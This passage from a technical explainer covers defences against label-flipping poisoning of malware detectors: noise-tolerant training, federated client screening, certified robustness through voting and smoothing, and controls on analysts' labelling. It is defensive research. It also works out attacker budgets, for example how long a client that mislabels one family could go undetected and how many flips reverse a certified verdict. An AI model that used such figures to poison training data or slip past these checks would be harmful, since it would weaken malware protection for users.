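Behavioural traces would also need their own label-free encoder. The simplest candidate is the count of three-call combinations described earlier, which developers compute without labels. In Ramirez and colleagues' experiment, a nearest-neighbour detector using such counts was 98.6% accurate when the labels were correct. DINOv2 features reach 96.3% in a similar test on the photographs, so plain counts may already group that kind of trace well enough.

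Developers could also train a neural network on unlabelled traces to predict a missing system call from the calls around it. The network might represent two programs as similar even when their exact system call counts differ. No published work appears to have tested either approach for finding flipped labels on traces.

Dey and Islam warn that DINOv2 had already learned from similar photographs, and that an encoder may not form useful neighbourhoods on unfamiliar data. With malware, programs that crash leave nearly empty traces, which an encoder would place close together whether or not the programs were harmful. An encoder trained only in a sandbox might also fail to recognise the same behaviour on users' machines.

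Developers could count how many trusted malicious traces lie mainly among benign ones before relying on a neighbour test. Dey and Islam did this for pairs of photograph classes. Their class-average test removed the backdoor for the one tested pair with a count of zero, but attack success stayed at about 24% for three pairs with counts of 72, 82 and 265. They note that the count leaves out flips that hide each other, which a family-targeted attack depends on.

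### Training methods meant to tolerate false labels

The noise-corrected losses described earlier can undo the shift in scores that class-wide flipping causes, but they can't restore the rank of one family. Bal and colleagues tested support vector machines with a related correction that assumes every label was equally likely to flip. When 40% of the film-review labels were deliberately selected and flipped, the corrected classifier was 85.2% accurate, slightly worse than the uncorrected one.

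Their own method, FLORAL, trains a support vector machine with adversarial training, which exposes a model to simulated attacks while it learns. In each round, a simulated attacker finds the training samples that most influence the decision boundary and flips the labels of a random selection of them. The model then takes one training step on the altered labels. The table compares FLORAL with an ordinary support vector machine and with RoBERTa, a language model that Bal and colleagues trained further on the same reviews.

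| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary support vector machine | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the ordinary support vector machine provides almost nine points of the large improvement over RoBERTa that Bal and colleagues emphasise, and adversarial training adds only half a point. Adversarial training helped more on a synthetic dataset with two features, where it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 86.5% with 20% of the labels flipped. FLORAL also corrected only 25% to 35% of the false labels it started with.

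The simulated attacker flips the labels of influential samples across the whole dataset. Training against this attack may not prepare a model for one that mislabels most of a small malware family.

In federated learning, the server can look for dishonest clients instead of individual false labels. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), each client reported how often the shared model's predictions matched the client's labels in each class. The server calculated an expected accuracy from the client's mix of classes, and lowered its trust in clients that reported less. It also checked whether each client's update to the model's last layer pointed in an unusual direction.

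The model reached 72.0% accuracy when 40% of clients swapped all their image labels in pairs. The best rival defence reached 69.2%, and plain averaging reached 44.2%. The server excluded every attacker and no honest client. Detection was less reliable when attackers falsified their reports and the clients' data differed greatly.

A client that mislabels only one family would be much harder to catch. If that family makes up 1% of the client's data, the client's reported accuracy falls by about one percentage point. Trust falls in proportion to the square of the shortfall in accuracy, so under the published settings for 20 clients, trust would take roughly 4,750 rounds to fall to the level that triggers a warning, and the experiment with those settings lasted 100 rounds. The check on update direction might still detect the client, but Rahman and colleagues did not test such a small attack.

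### Guarantees against a stated number of flips

A certificate proves that a particular prediction would stay the same if up to a stated number of training labels changed. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) obtains certificates by voting. Developers divide the training set into separate parts without looking at the labels, train one model on each part, and let the models vote on each new program, so each label can affect only one model's vote.

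Suppose 101 models vote 80 to 21 that a program is malicious. In the worst case, each flipped label changes one vote from malicious to benign. After 29 flips the vote is 51 to 50, so the verdict is still malicious, but a 30th flip could reverse it. The number of flips guaranteed not to change the verdict is half the lead, rounded down. Here, (80 − 21)/2 = 29.5, which rounds down to 29.

This guarantee also holds when the attacker has already changed the training set. If developers observe an 80 to 21 vote and the attacker flipped at most 29 labels, the original labels would have produced the same verdict. The certificate doesn't prove that the verdict is correct, because a large, stable majority can still misclassify malware as benign. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger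 doesn't work without poisoned training data.

Malware detection weakens the guarantee in three ways:

- To keep false alarms rare, developers might require 75 votes before calling a program malicious. A program with 80 votes would then be safe against only five flips, and the sixth could hide it.
- One false verdict can mislabel several traces. If each file has four traces and they go to different models, the 29 flips correspond to only seven files. Keeping all traces of a file in the same part avoids this.
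- Dividing the data leaves each model with few examples of a rare family. With 101 parts, each model would see about two traces of the 200-trace family, and might not learn to recognise it at all.

The majority rule also limits certificates. If a detector learns about a family only from that family's labels, no valid certificate at a threshold of 1/2 can exceed 100 flips for a family of 200 traces, or five for a family of ten.

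Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, used random noise instead of separate parts. Imagine training on every possible random relabelling of the data, in which each label flips with probability q. The final prediction is the one that most of these relabellings would produce. If a share p of them agree, the simplest version of the guarantee covers r flips, where r is

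ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))),

rounded down. With q = 10%, guaranteeing six flips requires that fewer than about one relabelling in six billion gives the other answer. No one could check that by training models repeatedly, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used a linear classifier for which they could calculate a bound directly. A tighter formula guarantees about twice as many flips.

A defended model was trained on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. For 81.3% of test photographs, its prediction was correct and guaranteed not to change if 23 training labels were flipped. An attacker allowed 23 flips for each test photograph could reduce an undefended model's accuracy to below 1%. The defence can reduce ordinary accuracy, which fell from 99.1% to 94.5% on handwritten ones and sevens.

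Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half the test predictions against 175 flipped labels, using the same 50,000 training photographs as Dey and Islam. Levine and Feizi used these photographs too and certified at least half the predictions against more than 300 flips, which is still only about 0.6% of the training labels.

Both methods can underestimate how many flips a model survives. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents the first exact certificate for neural networks. Because very wide networks behave like support vector machines with a particular measure of similarity, the researchers could combine the attacker's choice of flips and the resulting training into a single optimisation problem. Its solution shows whether any permitted attack can change the prediction.

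They tested it on graph data with only 10 or 20 labelled examples per class. On one two-class dataset with 20 labels in total, no prediction was safe if the attacker could choose a different set of four flips for each test example. When the attacker had to use the same flips for every test example, over 40% of predictions were still safe for every network shown. An attack on one malware family falls between these cases, because the same false labels must hide many similar programs but needn't affect anything else. The calculation becomes impractical beyond a few hundred training labels.

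*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) made exact certificates practical for larger datasets by using a heavily simplified support vector machine. The model's prediction is a sum of training labels weighted by their samples' similarity to the new sample. With two classes, the attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the prediction, one by one, until it changes. The certificate is the number of flips made before the prediction changes.

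They also improved the voting guarantee, which had assumed that a single flip could change a model's vote. If each of the 80 models voting "malicious" needed five flips, changing 30 votes would take 150 flips, and the guarantee would rise from 29 to 149. In one test on the 50,000 photographs, this method certified a median of 219 flips with ten models, compared with 173 with a thousand. Using fewer models would also give each one more examples of a rare malware family to learn from.

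These results are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones. They don't cover boosted trees, although simple voting works with any type of model. The image experiments also needed features that an attacker's labels could not influence, so a behavioural version would again depend on a good trace encoder trained without labels.

### Controls on the labelling process

A company can also make false labels harder to introduce or easier to notice. The evidence for such controls is much thinner than for sanitisation or certificates:

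| Control | What it could reveal or prevent | Evidence against flipped malware labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent labels | False verdicts by one analyst | Advice only |
| Logged and signed changes | Edits made after the analyst's verdict | Advice only |
| Limit on each reviewer's influence | Many false labels from one person | Advice only |
| Separately held, trusted data | Failures that false test labels would hide | Assumed in experiments, not tested as a control |
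| Recall for each family | Loss of detection for one family | Advice only |

Suppose a company sends a random 10% of "benign" verdicts to a second analyst, who can't see the first verdict and recognises 85% of malware, as the experts in Aonzo and colleagues' game did. Each false "benign" verdict then has an 8.5% chance of being contradicted. The chance of at least one contradiction is about 30% for four false verdicts, just over 80% for 19, and more than 99.9% for 101.

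One contradiction wouldn't prove much. The same experts called 26% of harmless programs malicious, so they would often contradict honest verdicts too. A cluster of contradictions involving one analyst and one malware family would be more informative.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If analysts sign every verdict and the system never overwrites old entries, an intruder can't change a stored label without leaving a mismatch. Developers should rebuild the training set from the signed records, or someone could alter the exported copy instead. A dishonest analyst can still sign a false verdict, but the signatures would let the company find all of that analyst's labels later and retrain without them.

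Limits on each reviewer's influence have to account for how training uses the labels. If no reviewer may supply more than 10% of a family's labels, one person could mislabel at most 20 of the 200 traces. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, an attacker would need 101 flips. But 20 is enough if reviewers' "benign" labels count ten times, which reduces the number needed to 19, or if the threshold is 0.983, which reduces it to four.

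Voting among several models could guarantee that a few dishonest reviewers cannot change some verdicts. Developers could train each model on a separate part of the training set and put all of one reviewer's labels in the same part, so that each reviewer affects only one model. If 11 models voted 9 to 2 that a program was malicious, three dishonest reviewers could not change the result, however many labels they had flipped. However, each model would learn from less data, and reviewers who specialise would produce uneven models. No one appears to have tested this arrangement.

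Paudice et al. and Taheri et al. both assumed that the attacker could not alter their validation data. A separately held test set gives the same protection only if different people label it and the ordinary labelling system can't overwrite it. Developers also shouldn't keep using it to adjust the detector's settings, because they would gradually come to fit that particular set.

If a detector normally catches nearly all of a family, a few samples from that family can reveal a complete failure, as the earlier example with eight samples showed. A weak detector tested on hundreds of families would probably miss every sample from some families by chance, so analysts would have to re-examine those programs before attributing the misses to flipped labels.
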